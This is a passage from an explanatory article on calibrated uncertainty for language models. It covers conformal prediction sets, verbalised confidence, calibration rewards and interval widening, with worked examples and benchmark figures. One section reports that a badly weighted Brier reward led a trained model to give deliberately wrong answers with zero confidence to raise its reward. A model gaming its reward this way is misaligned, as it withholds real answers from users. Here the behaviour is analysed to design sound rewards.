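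With the cut-off at 0.21 and the plastic bowl as the right answer, the metal bowl at 0.41 would add a penalty of about 0.20. Training would lower the metal bowl's score until it left the set. If the plastic bowl were below the cut-off, ψ would be near 0 and only the first term, the usual cross-entropy loss, would matter. The model first learns to get the right action into the set and then to get the wrong ones out. The cut-off changes as the model changes, so the procedure recomputes δ from calibration data at regular intervals. The final threshold used at deployment therefore has to come from fresh cases.

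The experiments used Gemma3-1B, a very small model, in a simulated grid world where an agent picks up keys, balls and boxes. The agent has six possible actions at each step, so the model didn't have to write any options. There were 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing. Before fine-tuning, the model was confidently wrong so often that every set contained all six actions and the agent asked for help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning with the cross-entropy term alone reduced the help rate to 12.7% at a 95% target. CoFineLLM reduced it further to 9.7%, and shrank the average set from 1.138 actions to 1.109. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the new term removed about a quarter of the remaining requests for help.

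Wang and colleagues trained with a 95% target and also tested the same models at other targets:

| Target coverage | Help rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without any question, ordinary | Missions without any question, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

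The benefit shrinks as the coverage target rises, and little remains at 96%. This is a drawback because the sets are largest at high targets, and users who need high coverage have the most questions to save.

Measured coverage was also well above the target, at 96% to 97% of missions when the target was 85%. Split conformal prediction should come much closer to its target. At the 85% target, 3.7% of steps had more than one action and the average set size was 1.037, which implies that no sets were empty. Perhaps the planner keeps its top action when nothing passes the threshold. That would be sensible for a robot, but the threshold would then no longer determine many of the sets.

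An earlier loss function, which Stutz and others designed for image classifiers in 2022, left the help rate at 100% on this task. It has no separate cross-entropy term, and its gradients are close to zero when the model starts out overconfident and wrong. CoFineLLM was also tested on 80 missions in a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, using the threshold from the original world. Its help rate was 6.0%, against 11.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, with 98% of missions covered. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to a new environment, so this result is encouraging only for changes of about the same size.

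## Sets the model writes out itself

LAC, APS and CoFineLLM all need token probabilities, which companies often hide. A verbalised set needs only the text of a reply, so anyone who can prompt a model can get one. How much the user can control the set's errors depends on the form of the request.

### Four ways to request a set

The table gives one request of each kind for the kitchen robot, with invented replies.

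| Form | Request | Possible reply | What the user can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list | "Which of options A to E could be right?" | Prediction set: [A, C] | Only the wording |
| List at a stated coverage | "List enough options to include the right one 90% of the time." | [A, C, D] | The coverage requested |
| Ranked list with confidences | "Give your three best guesses and the probability that each is right." | A: 0.6, C: 0.3, D: 0.1 | The number of guesses, and a cut-off on the confidences |
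| Numerical interval | "Give a 90% interval for the bowl's weight in grams." | [250, 400] | The coverage requested |

When the model writes only a list of possible answers, the user can't set the error rate. Adding "include anything that might be right" to the prompt will probably produce longer lists, but the user can't choose a 5% miss rate over a 15% one. Prompt Set, one of the baselines for KnowNo, used lists of this kind.

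A prompt can state the coverage a set should have, but nothing forces the model's lists to match it. Few studies seem to have tested such lists directly, and the evidence from intervals is discouraging. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that intervals requested at 99% contained the true answer about 65% of the time, and that requesting a different level barely changed the coverage. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports even lower figures for eleven models that estimated population statistics such as the prevalence of health conditions. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time.

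The ranked list gives the user the most information. A typical prompt, printed in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026), requests "4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct", with the guesses labelled G1 to G4 and the probabilities P1 to P4. Software can then drop every guess whose probability is below a cut-off, or add guesses until their total probability passes 1 − ε. As with token probabilities, neither rule reliably reaches a chosen error level unless the stated probabilities are accurate or someone has calibrated the cut-off on held-out examples.

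*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) uses a stricter version of the ranked list. The model proposes fewer than five answers, always includes "None of the above", and assigns confidences that add up to 1. "None of the above" serves the same purpose as KnowNo's "an option not listed here".

### What the written form gains

A written set can include the alternatives a model considered while reasoning. A set computed from letter probabilities tends to lose them, because probabilities read after the reasoning tend to concentrate on the option the model argued for. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model considering a feverish patient who is coughing up blood. The model discusses tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis in its reasoning, then lists all three in its reply, with confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

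The model can also judge the options together. Letter probabilities have to add up to 1, so if a person asks for a sponge and two identical sponges are on the counter, the two letters can't both get more than half. When the model writes out its own probabilities, it can give each sponge 95%. It can also leave out an option that only rewords another, or add one that wasn't on the original list.

Written confidence may contain information that the token probabilities lack. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In a separate prompt, each model rated its confidence in its own answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. But when the models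 could later decline to answer, the ratings helped to predict which questions they declined, even after allowing for the token probabilities. This is only weak evidence that written ratings would improve a prediction set, because it concerns which questions the models declined and not which answers were correct.

### Known biases of verbal confidence

**Overconfidence.** Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far confidences are off. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so zero means perfect calibration. Wang, Ma and Liu measured it for three prompts, which asked for a single answer with a confidence, two guesses with a confidence each, or a full distribution that included "None of the above" where the options weren't fixed. The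 figures below are for the answer with the highest confidence.

| Model | Task | One answer | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| | Open questions | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| | Open questions | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multiple choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
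| | Open questions | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

Larger models did better, and so did prompts that made the model consider alternatives. Accuracy hardly changed between prompts, so the better prompts helped by improving the confidences. Calibration was still poor on hard questions. On MedXpertQA, a difficult set of medical exam questions, GPT-4.1 got 42% right when it gave one answer and a confidence, with a calibration error of 0.56, so its average confidence must have been close to 98%. When it gave a full distribution instead, the error roughly halved to 0.29, which is still large.

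More reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found no consistent benefit from raising a model's reasoning effort, and Wang, Ma and Liu found that models with long reasoning often gave worse confidence estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did relatively well, with an average error of 0.154 for one answer and 0.104 for the full distribution.

**Round numbers.** *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) points out that models tend to give confidence values such as 0.8 and 0.9, or multiples of 0.05. This limits how finely a user can set a cut-off. If a third of all answers have a confidence of exactly 0.9, a cut-off of 0.90 keeps them all and 0.91 drops them all, so no cut-off can keep only the better ones.

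**Sensitivity to wording.** The table above also shows how much the prompt's wording matters. The same model can have two or three times the calibration error on the same questions under a different prompt. It's hard to predict which changes will matter. Raising the number of guesses from two to four made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B, and a longer prompt with detailed guidance on thinking about uncertainty didn't help either. Requiring the confidences to add up to 100% helped a lot. Without that rule, Qwen3-4B's calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.202 to 0.391, and the confidences for two guesses could add up to 110%.

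The best prompt also depends on the task. On olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B answered 73% correctly when it gave one answer and a confidence, but 67% when it had to produce a distribution. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a calculation usually leads to one result, so the model has no natural alternatives to list.

**Different sets on different runs.** Unless the software always picks the most probable next token, the same prompt can produce a different set each time. When Puri and colleagues ran a model ten times per medical question, with three distinct diagnoses in each set, the ten sets together contained about eight different diagnoses on average, compared with three if the sets had been identical. A robot could therefore get [A] on one run and act, then get [A, C] on the next and ask.

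Software has to extract the confidence from the model's text, and small models don't always follow the required format. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) asked a Qwen2.5-7B agent to state at every step how likely it was to finish its task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the untrained model followed the format only 8% of the time, and the software filled in 0.5 for the rest.

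That probably explains part of Hathidara's other result for the untrained agent. In the shop and two text-based game environments, the agent's confidence was little better than chance at distinguishing steps of successful attempts from steps of failed ones. A measure computed from the token probabilities did better in all three. After training on the confidences, the agent's confidence did better than that measure.

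### Calibration rewards

Training of this kind uses a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The most common one is the Brier score. If c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (c − y)². When the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

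Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score directly to the tokens that express confidence, so that the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest to p.

The second term, p(1 − p), causes trouble if the model is also learning to answer. It is zero when p = 1, but also when p = 0. A model can therefore avoid the whole penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. Their method, RLCR, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is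 y − (c − y)², and at the best confidence its average is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model gains by answering as well as it can.

Whether a reward is safe in this sense depends on the balance between its two parts, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the Brier penalty has weight k and the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward at the best confidence is p − kp(1 − p). This never falls as p rises if k is at most 1. At k = 2 it equals 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns zero, so the model earns more by giving one on every question it is more likely to get wrong than right.

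Tan and colleagues found this behaviour when they trained Qwen2.5-3B. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets, and some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of questions with some source paragraphs missing, the model trained with k = 2 answered 53% of the easiest questions and 10% of the hardest correctly, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for right answers. With k = 1, accuracy stayed close to normal. On one set of mathematics questions, however, even k = 2 did almost no harm.

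Among sound rewards, the exact formula seems to matter less. Hathidara tested six formulas on recordings of the shopping agent and found no clear difference between them. But Tan and colleagues found that formulas with lighter penalties for overconfidence tended to leave models more overconfident.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach raise a more serious objection. They report that training with the Brier score, which compares each confidence with a 0 or a 1, in practice pushes confidences towards those two values. In theory the best confidence is still p, but that holds on average over many similar cases, and training may not get there. If most confidences are near 0 or 1, no cut-off can separate the fairly safe answers from the very safe ones. Their alternative pools answers to many questions and finds the cut-off that keeps errors within a chosen tolerance. It then rewards the model for placing right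 answers above the cut-off and wrong ones below it, with a bonus for varied confidences. On mathematics tests, the share of questions a user could accept with at most 5% errors rose from 0.8% under RLCR to 42.4% with their method.

### Multi-Answer Reinforcement Learning

All these rewards score one answer at a time. Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to sets of answers in Multi-Answer Reinforcement Learning (March 2026). They reasoned that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, so the trained model tends to repeat the same answer across runs. They wanted the model to write K different answers in one reply, after one stretch of reasoning.

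Write A for the set of answers a₁ to a_K, q₁ to q_K for their confidences, and Y* for the answers that count as right. The reward has two parts:

R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*] − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*])²

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first sum counts the right answers in the set. The second part is the average Brier penalty over all K confidences. Suppose a set gives the plastic bowl 0.5, the metal bowl 0.4 and the recycling bin 0.1, and the plastic bowl is right. The penalty is (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01)/3 = 0.14 and the reward is 0.86. Each answer's penalty has a weight of only 1/K, well inside the limit of 1 that Tan and colleagues derived for single answers, so the model shouldn't gain by listing wrong answers on purpose.

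Under the method's formatting rules, a set that repeats an answer gets no reward. Where each question has one right answer, the model also loses its reward for correct formatting if the confidences add up to more than 1.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with K = 3 and three datasets that differ in why a set is useful:

- DDXPlus gives a patient's details and symptoms, and several diagnoses can count as right. One printed case has nine.
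- HotPotQA-Modified has questions with a single right answer, but with one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it removed.
- MBPP has short programming tasks that different programs can solve.

The table shows the average number of right answers in a set of three. All versions stated confidences, and the trained ones were trained with the Brier penalty.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Medical diagnosis | Questions with missing text | Programming |
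|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained further, asked for three answers | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Trained on single answers, asked for three | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Trained on single answers, run three times | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Trained to write sets | 0.77 | 0.27 | 1.38 |

Training a model to write sets clearly worked better than prompting alone. Asking for three answers from a model trained to give one closed only part of the gap. On the medical cases, a set took 510 tokens on average, compared with 1,378 for three separate replies. Removing the Brier penalty, which trains the model to state confidences, barely changed the number of right answers.

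The first answer was right less often on medical cases, 43% of the time instead of 55%, but more often on the programming tasks, where it improved from 27% to 48%. Puri and colleagues call the number of right answers "coverage", which matches the usual meaning only for the questions with missing text, because these have one right answer each. The sets contained that answer 27% of the time.

Puri and colleagues judged the confidences by their calibration error, computed separately for the first answer and for the set as a whole. The set's confidence is the chance that it contains at least one right answer. Where only one answer can be right, this is the sum of the answers' confidences, q₁, q₂ and q₃. Where several can be right, it is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃), which treats the answers as independent. The patient with confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 therefore gets a set confidence of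 about 0.71.

| Dataset | Set, trained without Brier penalty | Set, trained with Brier penalty | First answer, single-answer RLCR | First answer, set training with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Questions with missing text | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The medical result is very good, but on the questions with missing text, the penalty barely improved the sets, and the first answer was much worse calibrated than with single-answer training. Puri and colleagues found in the outputs that the model strongly tended to give three confidences that added up to 1. Since fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer, the total should usually have been far lower.

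The model can't have made its probabilities total 1 every time, because the calibration error would then have been at least 0.70. The actual error of 0.44 means that the totals averaged about 0.7 at most, which is still far above the calibrated total of 0.27. In principle training should have corrected this, but it can only reinforce low totals if the model sometimes writes them. The incentive to write them was also small. Each answer was right about 9% of the time, so writing one third for each instead of 0.09 lowers the score by roughly (0.33 − 0.09)² ≈ 0.06, while finding the right answer adds a full point.

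The same habit may have made the medical result look better than it was. The medical sets contained 0.77 right diagnoses on average, so confidences that add up to slightly less than 1 would roughly match that average even if the model had little skill at judging individual diagnoses. In two medical outputs that Puri and colleagues print, the confidences add up to exactly 1, although several diagnoses could be right at once. In the case with nine accepted diagnoses, the model gave 0.45 to pulmonary embolism, which wasn't one of them, and 0.35 to pneumonia and 0.20 to tuberculosis, which were.

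A "None of the above" entry might help, since the model could keep its total confidence at 1 while giving little of it to the named answers. Wang, Ma and Liu include one when they train models to write distributions for open questions. They apply the RLCR reward to the most confident answer and give a flat score of −1 to any reply whose confidences don't add up to 1. For Qwen3-4B on open questions, the calibration error of the top answer was 0.093, compared with 0.153 after training with two guesses and 0.254 with one answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with the set-level ones, because they measure a single answer and come from different questions.

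Training improved the rest of the distribution less. Wang, Ma and Liu scored the distribution with a Brier score summed over all the options, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. On MedXpertQA, training lowered the score only from 1.190 to 1.124. Giving n options equal confidence would score 1 − 1/n, which is below 1, so even after training the written distribution was worse than an even spread on these questions. A prediction set needs good confidences for its second and third members as well as for the top answer.

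The sets in Multi-Answer Reinforcement Learning always have K members, so their size doesn't indicate the model's uncertainty. A robot that asks whenever it has more than one option would ask every time, unless someone first removes the members whose confidence is below a cut-off.

### Why calibrated confidences do not guarantee coverage

Even with a calibration error of 0.02, adding answers until the set confidence passes 90% does not ensure that about 90% of the sets contain a right answer. The calibration error is an average over all the sets in a test, so it can be small even when the error is large for the most confident sets. Suppose one set in twenty has a stated confidence of 95%, but only 60% of those sets contain a right answer. They add just 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175 to the calibration error, so the total could still be 0.02. A user who relied on those sets would find no right answer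 in 40% of them. Puri and colleagues report a milder case on the medical data, where the stated confidences differ from the true frequencies at the high end.

A proper scoring rule gives accurate confidences the best average reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on a limited number of examples will learn to write them. The model didn't learn to do so on the questions with missing text, even though the model and the reward were the same as for the medical cases.

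A set of fixed size can't guarantee a chosen level of coverage, even if the model's confidences are accurate. If three diagnoses together have a 71% chance of including the correct one, the set covers 71% of such cases, and a user who wants 90% coverage needs more diagnoses. Puri and colleagues distinguish their model, which learns to list the K most likely answers, from conformal prediction, which is designed to cover a fixed share of cases.

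Unlike a conformal threshold, a low calibration error comes with no guarantee for a finite number of examples. A user can test written sets on held-out examples. If 360 of 400 sets contain the right answer, coverage is about 90%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But if the test shows only 75% coverage, a user with bare lists can adjust only the prompt. Ranked lists also include confidences, which the user can use as scores for a threshold.

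## Giving a written set a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction needs only a number for each candidate, which can come from either the model's written reply or its token probabilities. Written replies are harder to use because they often contain very few distinct numbers.

### A bare list

Suppose a robot's model answers each instruction with a list of options such as "[A, C]". The simplest nonconformity score gives an option 0 if it is on the list and 1 otherwise. A calibration case then scores 0 if the list includes the correct answer and 1 otherwise.

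Say a user runs 200 calibration cases and the list contains the correct answer in 165 of them. The sorted scores are 165 zeros followed by 35 ones. For a target of 85%, the required position is ⌈201 × 0.85⌉ = 171. The 171st score is 1, so the threshold is 1, every option passes, and the robot gets the whole candidate pool in every new case. For a target of 80%, the position is ⌈201 × 0.80⌉ = 161. The 161st score is 0, so the threshold is 0 and the set is the model's list, unchanged.

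Only these two outcomes are possible. If the coverage target is below 165/201, or about 82.1%, the list stays as it is, even for a target of 50%. If the target is higher, the set includes everything. The guarantee holds in both cases, but a user who wants slightly more coverage than the list offers gets sets that rule nothing out.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a "smoothed" version of conformal prediction that uses a random draw to reach the target exactly. For each option, the software counts the calibration scores larger than the option's own, adds a random fraction U of the scores that are equal (including the option's own), and divides by N + 1. It keeps the option if the result is above ε. In the example, an option that isn't on the list gets 36U/201, which is above 0.15 only if U is above about 0.84. The robot would therefore use the model's list in 84% of cases and the whole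 pool in the other 16%. At the 80% target, the list covers slightly too much, so the same rule returns an empty set about 3% of the time to bring coverage down. The statistics are correct, but this is a poor way to run a robot because the robot asks its extra questions on random instructions rather than on the hard ones.

### Ranks and confidences

A model can also write its options in order, with each option's rank as its score. Suppose that in the same 200 cases the correct answer comes first 130 times, second 32 times, third 20 times, fourth 12 times and last 6 times.

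| Target coverage | Position among the 200 scores | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 121 | rank 1 | first option |
| 80% | 161 | rank 2 | first two |
| 85% | 171 | rank 3 | first three |
| 95% | 191 | rank 4 | first four |

The sets now grow step by step as the threshold loosens, but at any one target they are all the same size, so the robot would ask about every instruction or about none. Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, proved a smoothed version of this. If k is the smallest number of top-ranked options that reaches the target, every set has k or k − 1 members, chosen at random. In the example, the top two options cover 81% and the top three cover 91%, so at an 85% target the third option would be added to 40% of the sets, however easy or hard the instruction was.

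Ranks are still useful when the numbers attached to the options are unreliable. Huang and colleagues removed the probabilities from APS, the cumulative score, and kept only the ranks. On ImageNet, where a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the average set for one network fell from 88 labels to 6. Much of that reduction came from excluding hundreds of very unlikely labels, which don't exist when a robot has only five options.

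Their own score, SAPS, keeps the ranks and a single probability, that of the top label:

score of the top option = u × p_max

score of the option at rank r = p_max + (r − 2 + u) × λ, for r of 2 or more

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight that the user tunes on other data. A high p_max raises the scores of all the lower-ranked options, which tends to keep them out of the set, so set size can vary with the model's confidence. At a 90% target on ImageNet, SAPS sets averaged 2.98 labels, compared with 20.95 for APS. A language model could write the ranking and the one confidence value that this score needs, although Huang and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers.

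If the model writes a confidence for every option, the score can be one minus that confidence, just as LAC uses one minus the probability. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 80%, the metal bowl 15% and the recycling bin 5%. A threshold of 0.50 keeps only the plastic bowl, 0.85 keeps both bowls and 0.95 keeps all three options. For a vaguer instruction, the model might write 45%, 40% and 15%. A threshold of 0.60 would keep two options for this instruction but only one for the first. As with token probabilities, inaccurate confidences don't affect the guarantee, but training that improves them can make the sets smaller.

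### Tied confidences

The models' tendency to write round numbers is a bigger obstacle here than their overconfidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used only eight different values over the whole dataset and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They found the same pattern on three other datasets and in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted between 1 and 13 distinct levels in 25 pairings of models and yes-or-no datasets, with GPT-5-nano using just one level on every dataset.

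An invented calibration set of 200 cases illustrates how this affects prediction sets. The table shows how often the model gave each of its five confidence values to the correct option.

| Confidence in the correct option | Score | Cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 40 | 130 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 25 | 155 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 35 | 190 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 10 | 200 |

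For an 85% target, the threshold is again the 171st score, one of 35 tied at 0.80. The sets therefore keep every option with at least 20% confidence and cover 190 of the 200 calibration cases, or 95%. Any target from 78% to 94% would give the same sets. If the model writes 80% for the plastic bowl and 20% for the metal one, the robot has to ask, even though the user accepted a 15% error rate.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves that ties can add at most d/(N + 1) to the coverage, where d is the number of scores in the tied block. Here the bound is 35/201, or about 17 percentage points. The actual excess is closer to 10 points, because 16 of the 35 tied cases were needed to reach position 171.

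Breaking ties at random removes the excess. Under the smoothed rule, an option with 20% confidence gets (10 + 36U)/201 and stays in the set if U is above 0.56, which happens 44% of the time. Coverage returns to 85% on average and the sets shrink. But the robot may act on an instruction today and ask about the identical one tomorrow, only because the random draw differed. Someone who cares mainly about safety may well prefer the oversized sets, since their only drawback is extra questions.

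The case for randomising is stronger in an experiment. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) points out that one method may give wider sets than another only because of rounding and ties, so its experiments use randomised cut-offs. A comparison of written confidences with token probabilities could have the same problem, because token probabilities, unlike written confidences, almost never tie.

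A better tie-break uses information about the case. Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets*, start from ranks. In their example, the top two labels cover 86% of cases and the top three cover 92%, so a 90% target requires the third label in two-thirds of the sets. They order the cases by the probability the model gives the third label and include it in the top two-thirds, rather than choosing cases at random. The same idea works in reverse for written confidences, with rank breaking ties in probability. Among options given 20%, the software could admit those the model ranked second before those it ranked third.

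Where token probabilities are available, Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to recover the differences that the written number hides. When a model writes "95", it had some probability of writing another digit in each place. They take the average over those alternatives:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

If the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit was 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, the averaged number is 87 + 3 = 90. On the film reviews, averaging produced 630 distinct values instead of eight. With the written numbers, a user could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the answers, but had to reject 39.7% to reach 98%, because there was no cut-off in between. With the averaged numbers, rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%. However, the averaged numbers were hardly better at separating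 right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with access to these probabilities could also have built a probability set.

The options are worse when only text is available. Sun and colleagues note that passing the confidences through a corrective curve doesn't help, because equal confidences stay equal. In their tests, asking ten differently worded or more specific questions about each case raised the number of distinct confidence levels to as many as 282, but it took ten times as many calls and made the ranking of cases worse for some strong models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better confidence reports than the usual 0 to 100. Changing the scale requires no extra calls, but models will presumably still report some numbers more often than others.

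### Widening an interval

Intervals avoid much of this trouble, because a miss has a size. If the model writes the interval [L, U] and the true value is y, the usual score is

s = max(L − y, y − U)

The score is negative if y lies inside the interval, zero if it lies on the edge, and otherwise the distance from y to the nearer end. After calibration, the software moves both ends outwards by the threshold q̂, giving the interval [L − q̂, U + q̂]. The true value lies in this new interval exactly when its score is at most q̂, so the rank argument applies unchanged. Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced the method in 2019 for intervals produced by a statistical model.

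For example, nine calibration questions might have the scores −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6. Four of the scores are zero or less, so the model's own intervals covered 44% of the answers. The model then writes [3, 5] for a new question.

| Target coverage | Position | Threshold | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | −1 | [4, 4] |
| 40% | 4 | 0 | [3, 5] |
| 80% | 8 | 3 | [0, 8] |
| 90% | 9 | 6 | [−3, 11] |

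At the 90% target, the worst miss among the nine questions determines the width of every future interval. How much this matters depends on the units. If the numbers are powers of ten, as in some of the experiments below, calibration turns the model's estimate of "between a thousand and a hundred thousand" into "between a thousandth and a hundred billion".

Adding a constant makes little sense when the quantities differ greatly in scale, because three units is a lot for a proportion but negligible for a salary. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* therefore divides each estimate's error by the width of the model's interval, U − L. With ŷ as the model's best estimate, the score is |y − ŷ|/(U − L) and the new interval is ŷ ± q̂(U − L). Wide intervals then grow more than narrow ones, which makes sense if the model writes wider intervals when its estimates are less reliable. The method fails if the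 model writes an interval of zero width, because multiplying that width by q̂ still gives zero.

Some quantities can only be whole numbers, such as how many blocks a person means by "a handful". *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to handle this for models that rate texts from 1 to 5, with intervals built from token scores. Rounding the ends of an interval inwards turns [2.2, 3.9] into the single rating 3. This loses no coverage, because the parts cut off contain no possible rating. A robot could round an interval for the number of blocks in the same way to get a short list of options.

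Calibration has to be the last step. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, takes intervals from several models that rate the same text and averages their endpoints, giving more weight to models that have been reliable. The averaged interval has no guarantee even when each model's interval has one, so Liu computes the max(L − y, y − U) score for it on a fresh set of examples and widens the interval again. This extra set takes 10% of the data, which is only about 20 examples in the smaller datasets of about 200.

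### The FermiEval experiments

In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues compared written intervals, sets computed from log-probabilities and conformally widened intervals on the same questions. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses estimation problems from Science Olympiad, a school competition. A typical question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so the answer here is 13, or about ten trillion. They used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing.

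For the written intervals, the prompt named a coverage level and asked for two whole numbers, L and U, as exponents. For the log-probability sets, the model answered with a single integer. The software took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, rescaled them to add up to 1, and added integers to the set from most to least probable until their total probability passed the target. Only GPT-4o-mini's interface returned enough probabilities for this.

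The coverage of about 65% for written 99% intervals is an average over the models. For GPT-4o-mini alone, the figures before any conformal step were:

| Target coverage | Written intervals | Log-probability sets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Coverage of the log-probability sets was much closer to the target, though the shortfall also grew as the target rose. Conformal widening brought the written intervals' coverage close to the target for every model.

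Coverage alone would reward enormous intervals, so Epstein and colleagues also computed the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width:

score = (U − L) + (2/ε) × distance from y to the interval

Lower scores are better. At a 90% target, the interval [3, 5] scores 2, its width, if the answer is 4. If the answer is 6, a penalty of 20 for missing it raises the score to 22. The penalty rises with the target, so scores are comparable only within a column.

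| Model | Method | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Written | 30.96 | 63.73 | 321.91 |
| | Written, then widened | 21.57 | 43.62 | 122.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Written | 27.92 | 55.58 | 237.57 |
| | Log-probabilities | 33.32 | 52.70 | 191.03 |
| | Written, then widened | 20.78 | 42.68 | 108.98 |
| Grok | Written | 28.93 | 59.25 | 318.56 |
| | Written, then widened | 23.32 | 42.57 | 125.31 |

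Widening improved every score, by an average of about 25% at the 90% target, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. (The abstract gives 54% at 99%, which is the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone.) The log-probability sets scored better than the raw written intervals at the 95% and 99% targets but worse at 90%, even though they covered far more answers there. This may be partly because the scoring treats a set as the full range from its smallest to its largest member, so a set of 2, 3 and 11 counts as nine units wide.

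The scores also show that a calibrated interval can have little practical value. At the 99% target, each power of ten between a missed answer and the interval adds 200 points to the score. GPT-4o-mini missed 36% of the answers and scored 238, so its misses were more than three powers of ten outside the interval on average. After widening, only about 1% of answers should fall outside, but the score was still 109. That is possible only if the intervals spanned dozens of powers of ten, the remaining misses were dozens of powers of ten away, or some of both. An interval that wide meets its coverage target but is almost useless for estimating the number of pennies in Pennsylvania. The results at 90% are more useful.

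Only the written sets in the table went through conformal calibration, so the table isn't a fair comparison between written sets and probability sets. Epstein and colleagues describe the log-probability method as a lightweight substitute for when no calibration data are available, with no coverage guarantee, although they did use the training questions to choose its temperature. Had they calibrated the log-probability ranges too, those ranges would have needed less widening, because they started much closer to the target, and they might have performed better than the written ones.

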